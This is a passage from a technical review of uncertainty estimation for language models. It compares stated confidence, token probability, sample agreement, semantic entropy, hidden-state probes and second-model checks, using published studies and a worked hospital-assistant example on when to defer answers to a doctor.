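In the hospital's invented record, the correlation between token warnings and agreement warnings is 0.53. Suppose the warnings stayed the same but the errors occurred on different questions, so that the assistant was wrong on 5.8% of questions without an agreement warning and 56% of questions with one, regardless of token probability. The correlation would still be 0.53, but token probability would provide no information about errors beyond what agreement already provides.

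Two signals can be strongly correlated and still differ in a useful way. Suppose both warn on 200 of 1,000 questions, and the second also warns on 20 others, all of them errors. Their correlation is 0.94. If the first signal alone misses 40 errors, adding the second cuts that to 20.

A weak correlation is just as hard to interpret. A random number correlates with nothing and adds nothing. Two good signals should correlate to some extent, because both react to errors. If their mistakes are independent, the covariance of their warnings is

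$$\pi(1-\pi)(t_1-a_1)(t_2-a_2),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's error rate, $t$ is the share of wrong answers a signal flags and $a$ is its false-alarm rate. With an error rate of 20%, two signals that each flag 80% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones have a correlation of 0.34. If they flag 30% and 20%, the correlation is only 0.01. So a correlation near zero may just mean that both signals are weak.

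A better test is how much a second signal $S_2$ improves the prediction of errors once the first, $S_1$, is known. In information theory this is the conditional mutual information,

$$I(E; S_2 \mid S_1) = H(E \mid S_1) - H(E \mid S_1, S_2),$$

where $E$ records whether the answer is wrong and $H$ is the entropy that remains after reading the signals. On the hospital's record, token probability alone removes 15% of the entropy of $E$, agreement alone removes 30%, and the two together remove 31%. Agreement therefore adds a great deal to token probability, which adds almost nothing in return. A correlation can't show this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

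Added information changes whether the AI defers only when it moves a question across the threshold. For the hospital, using token probability along with agreement reduces the total harm from errors and deferrals if an error is 15 times as bad as a deferral, but not if it is five times as bad.

### Stated confidence and token probability

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of these two signals in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, 16 base and 14 instruction-tuned, on eight classification tasks and two with free-form answers. On the classification tasks, each model picked an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared that rating with the probability the model gave to the chosen option's token.

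The average correlation between the two signals on individual questions was 0.135, so each accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. Zhang and colleagues also averaged each signal for every combination of model, task and prompt, and the correlation between these averages was 0.48. Most of this higher figure comes from pooling instruction-tuned models, which tend to score high on both signals, with base models, which tend to score lower on both. The correlation between the averages was 0.26 among base models and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models. The question-level figure is the relevant one for a hospital that runs one model with one prompt.

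Instruction tuning had mixed effects at that level. The mean correlation was 0.172 for tuned models and 0.118 for base models, a difference that could be due to chance. But tuning raised the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.191 to 0.287. Correlation tended to rise with model size among base models but stayed flat or fell among tuned models.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to bunching in the scores. Larger tuned models often give their chosen option a probability close to 1, and their stated confidence clusters at 8 to 10. When nearly every question gets the same score, little variation is left to correlate. Seifi and colleagues found the same bunching in models that read images, where 80.7% of readable confidence statements were at the maximum, whether or not the answer was right. At that rate, about 65% of pairs of questions are tied at the top, so stated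 confidence can't rank them.

Changes between model versions fit this account. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the standard deviation of stated confidence in the 14-billion-parameter base model fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points, and the average correlation for Qwen models fell from 0.340 to 0.218. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, both the spread and the correlation rose. In a regression over 363 settings, a wider spread of stated confidence was associated with a higher correlation. But model size had an equally large coefficient, so bunching probably isn't the whole explanation, and the regression can't establish causes.

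The wording of the prompt can also change how closely stated confidence matches token probability. In tests on three models, opening with praise such as "You are a genius" raised average stated confidence from 8.43 to 8.81 and lowered its correlation with token probability from 0.266 to 0.130. Criticism and irrelevant sentences had similar effects. A designer who measures the correlation under one prompt can't assume it holds under another.

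It is still unclear whether stated confidence adds evidence beyond token probability or is just a less precise version of it. A small experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano suggests that it adds some. Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers per question and took a vote. A plain majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised this to 78.3%. The plain vote used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so the change of prompt may account for part of the gain.

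### Correlations for other pairs of signals

Studies of other pairs of signals use different tasks and statistics. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, had two models rate the words or tokens in translations from English into five languages. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks, including short questions and answers based on supplied documents.

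The nearest measurement for conformal set size is in *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (Walls, Barry and colleagues, 2026), which compares set size with entropy on telescope images. The nearest for entropy and plain agreement is in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), which samples completions at each step of a chain of reasoning and checks whether entropy and the top answer's share each change steadily in one direction.

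In the table, a positive correlation means that the two signals tend to agree about which answers are uncertain.

| Pair of signals | Result | Models and task | Sample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence and option probability | Pearson, 0.135 on average | 30 open models, eight classification tasks | Up to 200 questions per task | Zhang and colleagues |
| Stated confidence and semantic entropy | Pearson, −0.03 to 0.59 | 20 Llama and Mistral models, trivia | 5 runs per question | Zhang and colleagues |
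| Stated confidence and semantic entropy | Pearson, −0.15 to 0.25 | The same 20 models, questions about a passage | 5 runs per question | Zhang and colleagues |
| Stated confidence and token probability or entropy | Little to no correlation | Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B, translation | 534 sentences per language | Marashian and colleagues |
| First-token confidence and semantic agreement | Correlation, 0.54 to 0.76 | Three open models, short factual questions | 1,000 questions per set | Gabriel and Wang |
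| Sequence probability and CoCoA | Spearman, at least 0.78 on average | Three open models, four tasks | About 2,000 responses per task | Agnimo and colleagues |
| Trend in entropy and trend in the top answer's share | Same result for 298 of 300 chains | Reasoning with numerical answers | 300 chains | *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* |
| Conformal set size and entropy | Pearson, 0.15 | Two image classifiers, radio galaxies | 157 test images | Walls and colleagues |

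Several of these figures partly reflect how the researchers built or tested the signals. CoCoA is calculated partly from sequence probability, so the two have to correlate. The weak results for questions about a passage may be partly due to the prompt, which attached random confidence scores to the example answers. A model that imitated those examples would also produce random scores.

In the translation study, stated and token-based confidence were almost uncorrelated but found errors about equally well, which suggests that each held useful evidence. Both were still poor at finding errors, with an average F1 score (which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right) of 0.10 to 0.17, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for random guessing. Two signals this weak could be almost uncorrelated whether or not combining them would help.

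Two signals can also correlate because both depend on response length. Agnimo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between a response's length in tokens and a score based on the model's attention weights. On tasks with supplied documents, 27% of the shortest fifth of one Llama model's responses contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Any two scores that grow with length would therefore correlate there, and both would seem to detect hallucinations. The researchers caution that their correlations don't establish whether combining scores would improve detection.

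The low correlation between conformal set size and entropy is a poor guide to language models. Walls and colleagues took the sets from one network and the entropy from another, so the correlation partly reflects differences between the networks. The sets could hold at most three classes, and raising the coverage target from 84% to 85% enlarged many one-class sets. With 157 images, a 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0 to 0.30.

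No published study appears to report a question-by-question correlation between any two of semantic entropy, plain agreement and conformal set size for a language model. The near-identical trends in entropy and the top answer's share are only indirect evidence, because they describe changes within one chain of reasoning. Entropy and agreement can still rank two questions in opposite orders. For example, a 6–1–1–1–1 split of ten answers has more agreement than a 5–5 split but also higher entropy.

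Theory links set size and entropy only on average. Wang, Kuang and colleagues cite a bound under which small sets imply low entropy in the right answer given the question. If 95% sets for four-option questions always held one answer, that entropy would average at most

$$-(0.05\ln 0.05 + 0.95\ln 0.95) + 0.05\ln 3 \approx 0.25 \text{ nats}.$$

The bound concerns how uncertain the right answer is, whereas semantic entropy measures the spread of the model's answers. The two can move in opposite directions. *Conformal Correction for Efficiency May be at Odds with Entropy* (2025) reports that, after accuracy stops improving in training, the model's entropy can keep falling while its conformal sets grow. We would expect this if the model were becoming overconfident.

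### How much a second signal adds

Some studies measure the added information directly. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* tests stated confidence and sample agreement on three open reasoning models and 17 tasks. It combines the two signals by taking their unweighted average. When there are several runs, stated confidence is the average over the runs that gave the most common answer. The table shows AUROC.

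| Signal | Maths | Other technical subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 runs | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 runs | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both, 2 runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both, 8 runs | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement and stated confidence over two runs works better than using either signal alone over eight. Part of this gain arises because two runs can only match or differ, so agreement leaves all questions with matching runs tied, and stated confidence breaks the ties. Comparing the combination with each signal at eight runs is a stricter test of whether the signals carry different information. With eight runs, the combination beats the better single signal by 0.070 in maths, 0.037 in other technical subjects and 0.044 in the humanities,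 but by only 0.013 on law questions.

These gains are larger than the average gain of 0.021 that Gabriel and Wang found when they added semantic agreement to first-token confidence. The two studies used different models and questions, but the difference makes sense because first-token confidence and agreement both summarise the model's distribution over answers, while stated confidence doesn't have to follow it. On this evidence, a conflict between stated confidence and agreement deserves more attention than one between two measures of the same distribution.

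A signal that is poor by itself can still help when combined with others, as the "UNKNOWN" reply did in Seifi and colleagues' system. Phillips and colleagues also got better results by combining signals with moderate rank correlations, between 0.34 and 0.54.

### Information lost on the way to an answer

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, offer a general reason to expect some signals to contain more information than others. They distinguish four points at which a method can observe uncertainty as the model computes an answer:

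1. The updates that each component of the network makes to the model's running internal state.
2. The internal state itself, a long list of numbers that is the sum of those updates.
3. The probabilities of the next token, calculated from the internal state.
4. The probabilities of different meanings, found by grouping possible answers.

Each stage can be calculated from the one before, but not the other way round. Adding up the updates hides which component made which change. The step from internal state to token probabilities discards the overall scale of the state, and grouping by meaning discards the wording. If $O$ is what a method observes at one stage and $g(O)$ is the next stage, then

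$$I(E; g(O)) \le I(E; O).$$

A later stage can't contain more information about errors than an earlier one, but it may contain just as much if everything discarded was irrelevant. For instance, if only the meaning of an answer affects whether it is right, discarding the exact wording may lose no information about errors.

Liang and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict whether each answer was correct. The first probe used features of meaning from the model's answer and 20 samples. The others added features from each earlier stage in turn, so the test measured what those features added to sampling. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models.

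| Features available to the probe | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.879 | 0.908 | 0.787 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.890 | 0.911 | 0.792 |
| Plus internal state | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.793 |
| Plus updates by component | 0.904 | 0.931 | 0.794 |

AUROC rises with each step, but the total gain is only about 0.02 on the two sets of factual questions and less than 0.01 on multiple choice. The largest gain for any one model is on PopQA, where token probabilities and internal states together raise the tuned Qwen model's AUROC from 0.922 to 0.965. These results support the claimed order and show that the samples already contain most of the evidence these probes can use. The test doesn't measure how much 20 samples would add to a probe that already has the internal state.

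A signal can predict correctness well by itself yet add little to another signal. In a further experiment, Liang and colleagues split the internal state into a part that strongly affects the token probabilities and a part that affects them weakly. The weak part predicted correctness well alone, but adding it to the strong part barely improved the predictions.

### Why less information can predict errors better

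Token probability and semantic entropy discard different information, so either may predict errors better. The order of the four stages doesn't imply that token probability should do better, because the inequality compares everything a method could observe at one stage with everything it could observe at the next. A sequence probability is only a single number taken from the full distribution over strings, and that number isn't enough to calculate semantic entropy.

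Sequence probability mixes meaning and wording. If $s$ is the answer's exact wording and $c$ its meaning, then

$$\ln P(s \mid x) = \ln P(c \mid x) + \ln P(s \mid c, x).$$

The second term measures how predictable the wording is once the meaning is fixed. Suppose one question has an answer with a 0.90 chance of being right and twenty equally likely wordings, while another has an answer with a 0.50 chance and only one wording. If the model's probabilities for the meanings are accurate, each wording of the first answer has a sequence probability of 0.045, and the second answer has 0.50. Ranking by sequence probability would therefore defer the first answer before the second, even though the first is more likely to be right. Adding up the probabilities of wordings that share a meaning corrects the order.

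Variation in wording seems to be mostly noise. Liang and colleagues found that variation in wording among answers with the same meaning was only weakly correlated with correctness. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports a similar result for programming, where two programs can look different and do the same thing. Semantic entropy tracks correctness much better than token-level entropy does when programs are grouped by their behaviour.

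Richer observations are also harder to use. In the probe experiment, adding token probabilities lowered the base Qwen model's AUROC on PopQA from 0.909 to 0.906, and adding component updates lowered the tuned model's from 0.965 to 0.960. Extra features can't remove information, so these small drops must come from fitting or random variation. Methods with fixed formulas can fail too. One that compares the internal states of different samples did no better than chance on MMLU, because samples of a single option letter produced nearly identical states.

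With only 200 recorded errors, the hospital can estimate weights for two or three summary scores much more reliably than for several thousand numbers in an internal state.

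## Confident errors that agreement does not reveal

Neither signal gave a warning on 600 of the hospital's 1,000 past questions. The assistant answered 570 of these correctly and 30 incorrectly. No rule based only on the two warnings, whether simple or fitted, can defer the 30 errors without also deferring the 570 correct answers. Researchers disagree about how common such confident errors are and where a system could find evidence of them.

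### Why every signal can look safe at once

As with the patients who had identical blood results, a model can put almost all its probability on a wrong answer. If a patient lacks folate but the model gives one wording of the answer "B12" a probability of 0.98, the token probability is high, ten samples all match 82% of the time ($0.98^{10}$), and the conformal set contains only B12. All four signals then usually look safe because they come from the same distribution.

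How much reassurance calm signals should give depends on how often wrong answers also look calm:

$$\text{odds of error when calm} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of wrong answers that look calm}}{\text{share of right answers that look calm}}.$$

In the hospital's record, 15% of wrong answers and 71% of right ones look calm, so the chance of error falls from 20% to 5% when an answer looks calm. If half of the wrong answers looked calm, it would fall only to 15%. Adding another signal computed from the same samples hardly helps.

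In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better formula could detect errors more accurately from the same samples. They trained a neural network on all the pairwise entailment scores among ten samples and treated its AUROC as an approximate upper limit. The best existing uncertainty scores already came close to that limit.

### How often models repeat their errors

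In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) count an error as self-consistent when 15 samples all have the same meaning as the model's wrong answer. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours agreement. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, so they make up a larger share of a bigger model's mistakes.

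They then tested several detectors on each kind of error separately, mixing the errors with correct answers. The table gives each detector's average AUROC across four models and two sets of questions. The probes, which predict errors from the model's hidden (internal) state, were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
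| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probes of the model and of a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail in the last column, because Tan and colleagues chose those errors for the agreement among the model's answers. It can even do worse than chance, since all of these errors have zero entropy and some right answers have more. The weaker performance of token probability is more informative, because the selection did not guarantee it. The probe also did worse, so even the hidden state separates repeated errors from right answers less clearly.

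When all of a model's samples agree, some evidence of error can remain in the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into token probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities don't preserve the logits' overall level. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) builds a score from the logits and tests it on questions where all the samples had the same meaning. On these questions, semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.50, while the logit-based score reached 0.59 to 0.67, which is better but still a weak basis for answering medical questions. The paper's precision figures imply that 14% to 25% of the unanimous answers were wrong in three of the four tests, and 44% in the fourth, which used Qwen3-8B on Chinese factual questions.

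### Reasoning and stronger models

Reasoning before answering makes errors rarer but more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which keeps the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings the same. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the chance that two of the wrong samples match is

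$$\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

With six wrong samples, five saying folate and one B6, this is 20/30, or 0.67. Reasoning raised the figure in all ten comparisons of model and question set, by a median of 0.13. The reasoning mode gets fewer problems wrong, so part of the rise could have come from comparing different problems, but the rise was almost as large (0.12) on problems that both modes often got wrong. The share of problems on which most samples were wrong fell from 37% to 14% with reasoning on. Agreement also separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well. On question sets not used for fitting, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger.

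In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs by 53 members of a graduate course, who drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of the results, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level in 62% of its results and was wrong in 36% of those. The exact model versions used in the course weren't recorded, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions and again found more agreement but no better accuracy in the larger model.

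Some of this agreement came from an option's position in the list. When Ding shuffled the options, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same on only 56% of the questions, and mini's on 35%. Repeating a multiple-choice question with the options in a new order is therefore a useful check that needs no second model.

Newer models show the same pattern. Ding drew ten answers per question from three Claude models. Opus 4.7, the largest, reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions and was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 20% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models including GPT-5 answered questions from the US law school admission test five times each, and all five answers matched on 89% to 97% of questions. When the models were wrong, they typically gave the same wrong answer all five times. Taking GPT-5's majority answer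 instead of its first corrected its answers to only 18 of 1,037 questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but there appears to be no comparable published test of them.

A strong model's unanimous answers are still usually right, but mainly because most of the model's answers are right. Suppose a model errs on 2% of questions and is unanimous on 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Unanimity then lowers the chance of error only from 2% to 1.9%.

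Agreement is still useful because it catches errors that vary from sample to sample, and a weak model makes many of these. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that Apple runs on its devices, and agreement across five samples was the only signal that reliably separated right from wrong answers on both trivia and maths. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99% and was barely better than chance at separating them, with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.52.

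### What a hidden-state probe adds

Phillips and colleagues tested whether a probe can tell correct answers from wrong ones when both have zero semantic entropy. They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ, and MedicalQA, which turns medical exam questions into open ones. For each question, they graded one answer and computed semantic entropy from ten others. The probe was a logistic regression on the model's hidden state just before it began to answer, trained on 700 graded answers per set. A second logistic regression combined the probe's output with the entropy.

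Many of Qwen's answers on TriviaQA, both right and wrong, had zero entropy. The probe gave these answers a range of scores, often indicating higher risk for the wrong ones. Each cell below gives the AUROC for entropy, the probe, and both combined, in that order. The rank correlation is between entropy and the probe's score on TriviaQA.

| Model | Rank correlation | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
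|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.88 / 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.69 / 0.64 / 0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.54 | 0.84 / 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.72 / 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.67 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.34 | 0.75 / 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.78 / 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.79 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.50 | 0.82 / 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.57 / 0.63 |

These figures are more mixed than the consistent gains from combining that Phillips and colleagues describe. Adding the probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC in only five of the twelve cells, and in one of those, Qwen on BioASQ, by just 0.005. It raised AUROC more regularly when added to weaker scores, such as sequence probability.

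AUROC can also fail to reflect an improvement among the most confident answers. Suppose 40% of a model's answers have zero entropy and 18% of those are wrong. The strictest threshold that lets the system answer at all accepts the whole group, so its selective risk starts at 18%, and a looser threshold only adds riskier answers. A tie like this can produce the kind of minimum error rate that kept entropy scores from reaching a 15% target on BioASQ with Ministral. A probe can lower that minimum by ranking the tied answers. In that test, adding a probe reduced the average gap between the target error rate and the actual one from 7.1 to 6.1 percentage points, even though AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.79.

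The clearest exception to the benefit was MedicalQA, where the models got only 17% to 23% of the questions right. With Ministral, the probe was barely better than guessing, and adding it widened the same gap from 20 to 53 points. Phillips and colleagues attribute this to the models' low accuracy, which makes the probe hard to calibrate. The fitting method probably contributed too. They trained the combination on the same answers as the probe. Because a probe performs better on answers it was trained on than on new ones, the combination may have given the probe too much weight. A designer can avoid this by fitting the combination on answers held back from the probe's training.

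### Disagreement between models

A second model is another source of evidence, and using one doesn't require access to hidden states. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model's answers with those of several others of similar size. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two answers from the model, $q$ an answer from a comparison model chosen at random, and $s$ a measure of similarity in meaning. Then

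$$\text{self-disagreement} = 1 - E[s(r,r')],$$
$$\text{cross-model term} = E[s(r,r')] - E[s(r,q)].$$

The cross-model term is how much more the model agrees with itself than with the comparison models. Total uncertainty is this term plus the model's disagreement with itself. The self-agreement cancels in the sum, leaving $1 - E[s(r,q)]$, the average difference between the model's answers and those of the comparison models.

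Suppose the assistant answers B12 ten times out of ten, while the comparison models give B12 in only 40% of their answers. If similarity is 1 for the same vitamin and 0 otherwise, self-disagreement is 0 but total uncertainty is 0.6. The cross-model term can mislead when used alone. If the assistant splits 6–4 between B12 and folate while the others always give B12, its average similarity is 0.52 to its own answers and 0.60 to theirs. The term is then $0.52 - 0.60 = -0.08$, although the assistant is plainly unsure. On seven of the ten tasks that Hamidieh and colleagues tested, the term's average AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.60.

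The experiment used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 100 prompts from each task. It compared ten answers from one model with two from each of the five, so that the number of samples was equal. The last two columns below give accuracy when the system answers only the 80% of questions it is most certain about.

| Task | AUROC, one model | AUROC, five models | Accuracy, one model | Accuracy, five models |
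|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 0.58 | 0.73 | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 75.0% | 73.0% |

The gains in ranking are large on some tasks, but a system that defers only a fifth of its questions benefits little from them. More samples from the original model don't close the gap in ranking. In another test on TriviaQA, 20 samples from one model gave AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.84, while a single answer from each of five models gave 0.84 to 0.93. The method also raised AUROC on hard factual questions, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

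Hamidieh and colleagues pooled the tasks and found that, among the 5% of answers where the model disagreed with itself least, the cross-model term was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This gap shrank as self-disagreement rose. The method works best when a question has one right answer that every model would phrase in much the same way. In summarization, two good models can write different summaries that are both right, and the method counts the difference as uncertainty.

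### When to consult a second model

Xue and colleagues proposed a system that accepts an answer when a model's samples agree closely, rejects it when they scatter widely, and consults a second model only when agreement is intermediate. This saves computation, because checking every answer of a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one adds ten times the original computation. Hamidieh and colleagues object that this rule accepts confident errors without checking them.

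Consulting the second model selectively saved a modest number of calls in Xue and colleagues' experiments, which tested 20 pairs of models on three sets of questions. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, consulting it raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10, but keeping 95% of that gain required consulting it on 72% to 86.5% of the questions. Consulting it on 40% to 49% kept 70% of the gain. Both groups' experiments show that high agreement is no reason to rule out a check, but they don't settle whether checking the most consistent answers is better than checking the intermediate ones, because neither group compared the two for the same number of calls.

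The costs of errors and deferrals give a more general answer. Let $p$ be the chance of error given the signals so far, $L$ the cost of an error and $d$ the cost of a deferral, with a doctor who is always right. A further check costs $k$, flags a share $t$ of wrong answers and a share $a$ of right ones. If the system would otherwise answer, the check is worth its cost when

$$p\,t\,(L-d) - (1-p)\,a\,d > k.$$

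The first term is the saving from the errors it catches, and the second is the cost of the right answers it defers. If the system would otherwise defer, the check can pay by releasing right answers, and the condition is

$$(1-p)(1-a)\,d - p\,(1-t)(L-d) > k.$$

A check that can't change the decision is worth nothing. Even a perfect check is worth at most $p(L-d)$ in the first case and $(1-p)d$ in the second, so a designer can quickly rule out checks that take too many resources.

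Suppose a second model disagrees with 60% of the assistant's wrong answers and 8% of its right ones, regardless of the other signals. The table gives the maximum value per question of consulting this model when the penalty for deferring is 2.

| Signals so far | Chance of error | Value if an error costs 10 | Value if an error costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both calm | 5% | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Only token probability warns | 10% | 0.34 | 0.54 |
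| Only agreement warns | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Both warn | 63% | 0 | 0 |

When the harm of an error is set at 10, the check helps most on questions like the anaemia one. If the second model agrees on B12, the chance of error falls to about 5% and the assistant answers. If it disagrees, the chance rises to 45% and the assistant sends the question to the doctor. When the harm is set at 30, the check helps most on questions where both signals show low uncertainty. So Xue and colleagues' rule makes sense when checks use a lot of resources and errors do moderate harm, but when a missed error is very harmful, the assistant should check its confident answers first.

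### Checking in stages

The hospital can apply the same condition after each check and stop when no remaining check is worth its cost. With an error cost of 10, its record gives these totals for 1,000 questions, before paying for the checks:

1. **One answer.** The assistant writes an answer and reads its token probability. Deferring on a low reading gives a total cost of 1,260.
2. **Ten samples.** The assistant then samples every question. This catches 32 errors that had a high token probability and releases 120 questions that had a low one. Following agreement brings the total down to 980.
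3. **A second model.** The hospital consults it on the 720 questions without an agreement warning. It flags about 79 answers, of which 25 are wrong, and the total falls to about 887.
4. **A doctor.** About 359 questions reach the doctor. The assistant answers the other 641 and gets about 17 wrong, a selective risk of 2.6% instead of 5.8%.

A system that answered whenever token probability was high would skip the second stage for 680 questions, including 62 it would get wrong. Sampling ten answers to each of those questions saves 160 in total, or 0.24 per question, so it is worthwhile if the ten samples cost less than 0.24. Consulting the second model is worthwhile on all 720 questions if each call costs 0.05, but only on the 120 where token probability is low if each call costs 0.10.

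Stage 3 could use retrieval or a tool instead of the second model, or after it. A search of current guidelines can expose an outdated fact that every available model has learned, and a methylmalonic acid test can distinguish B12 deficiency from folate deficiency with evidence from this patient. Such checks may take more time or money, but their errors should overlap less with the assistant's. The condition above covers only the next check, so it can miss two checks that are worthwhile only when done together.

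Handing a hard question to a larger model is different from checking an answer against the larger model's. Ding simulated a system that passed low-agreement GPQA questions from smaller GPT-4.1 models to larger ones. Its accuracy peaked at 36%, below the 40% from using the mid-sized model for every question, because the largest model was no more accurate than the mid-sized one.

### Errors that models share

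Another model exposes a confident error only if it gives a different answer. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between models' errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer. Ding found much more overlap on GPQA. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as their general preferences among the options would predict. GPT-4.1 was wrong on roughly half of such questions, so Sonnet repeated about four in ten of its errors.

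The format explains part of the difference, because two models that both get a four-option question wrong have only three wrong options to choose from. Some GPQA questions may also have a wrong answer key, which would make two correct models appear to share an error. But similar training data could produce real shared errors, and these weaken the case for a second model. In the hospital's example with an error cost of 10, even a free check is worth making on calm questions only if the second model catches at least 38% of the confident errors at a false-alarm rate of 8%.

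Mixing model families helps somewhat. In *DISCOUQ*, Jiang (2026) had five agents with different instructions vote on each question. When all five ran on Qwen3.5 27B, the vote share had an AUROC of 0.798 on TruthfulQA. A team that also included Llama 3.1 8B disagreed less often, but its vote share had an AUROC of 0.881. The gain was smaller on yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, from 0.647 to 0.675. When every agent agrees, the vote share still can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

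Tan and colleagues instead gave the second model the first model's answer to read and trained a probe on the second model's hidden state. This raised the average AUROC on repeated errors from 0.75 to 0.83. When they compared different second models, even one with 3 billion parameters helped. But a designer needs access to the second model's hidden state and graded answers to train the probe.

Graded examples of confident errors are especially scarce. Only 30 of the hospital's 200 recorded errors came with no warning. Doctors could find more by grading a random sample of the answers that came with no warning. If 5% of those answers are wrong, doctors would have to grade about 20 to find each new error, or about 1,400 to bring the total from 30 to 100.

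## Ambiguous questions, changed conditions and tasks with many steps

Every question in the hospital's record has one right answer, the new questions resemble the old ones, and the assistant's job ends once it answers. A method for resolving conflicts that works under these conditions can fail when any of them changes.

### Questions with several right answers

Suppose a patient asks the assistant to name one food rich in vitamin B12. In ten runs, it answers liver four times, clams three times and salmon three times. Agreement is only 0.4 and semantic entropy is 1.09, so both signals indicate high uncertainty. But all ten answers are right, so deferring would waste the doctor's time.

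In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers. Many questions came from templates such as "Name one person who received this award between these years". Widening the range of years adds right answers without changing the rest of the question. The table gives Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy and average confidence in per cent.

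| | One right answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Sample agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Agreement is close to accuracy when a question has one right answer, but 26 points too low when it has six. Stated confidence and P(True) hardly change, so the gap between them and agreement widens as the number of right answers grows. A wide gap is therefore a reason to ask whether the question has several right answers, but it is weak evidence, because stated confidence is far too high even when there is only one.

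The problem can be worse with a better model. When questions had six right answers instead of one, agreement was 15.4 points lower for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 5.6 points lower for the 8-billion one. This is probably because the larger model knows more of the right answers and alternates among them.

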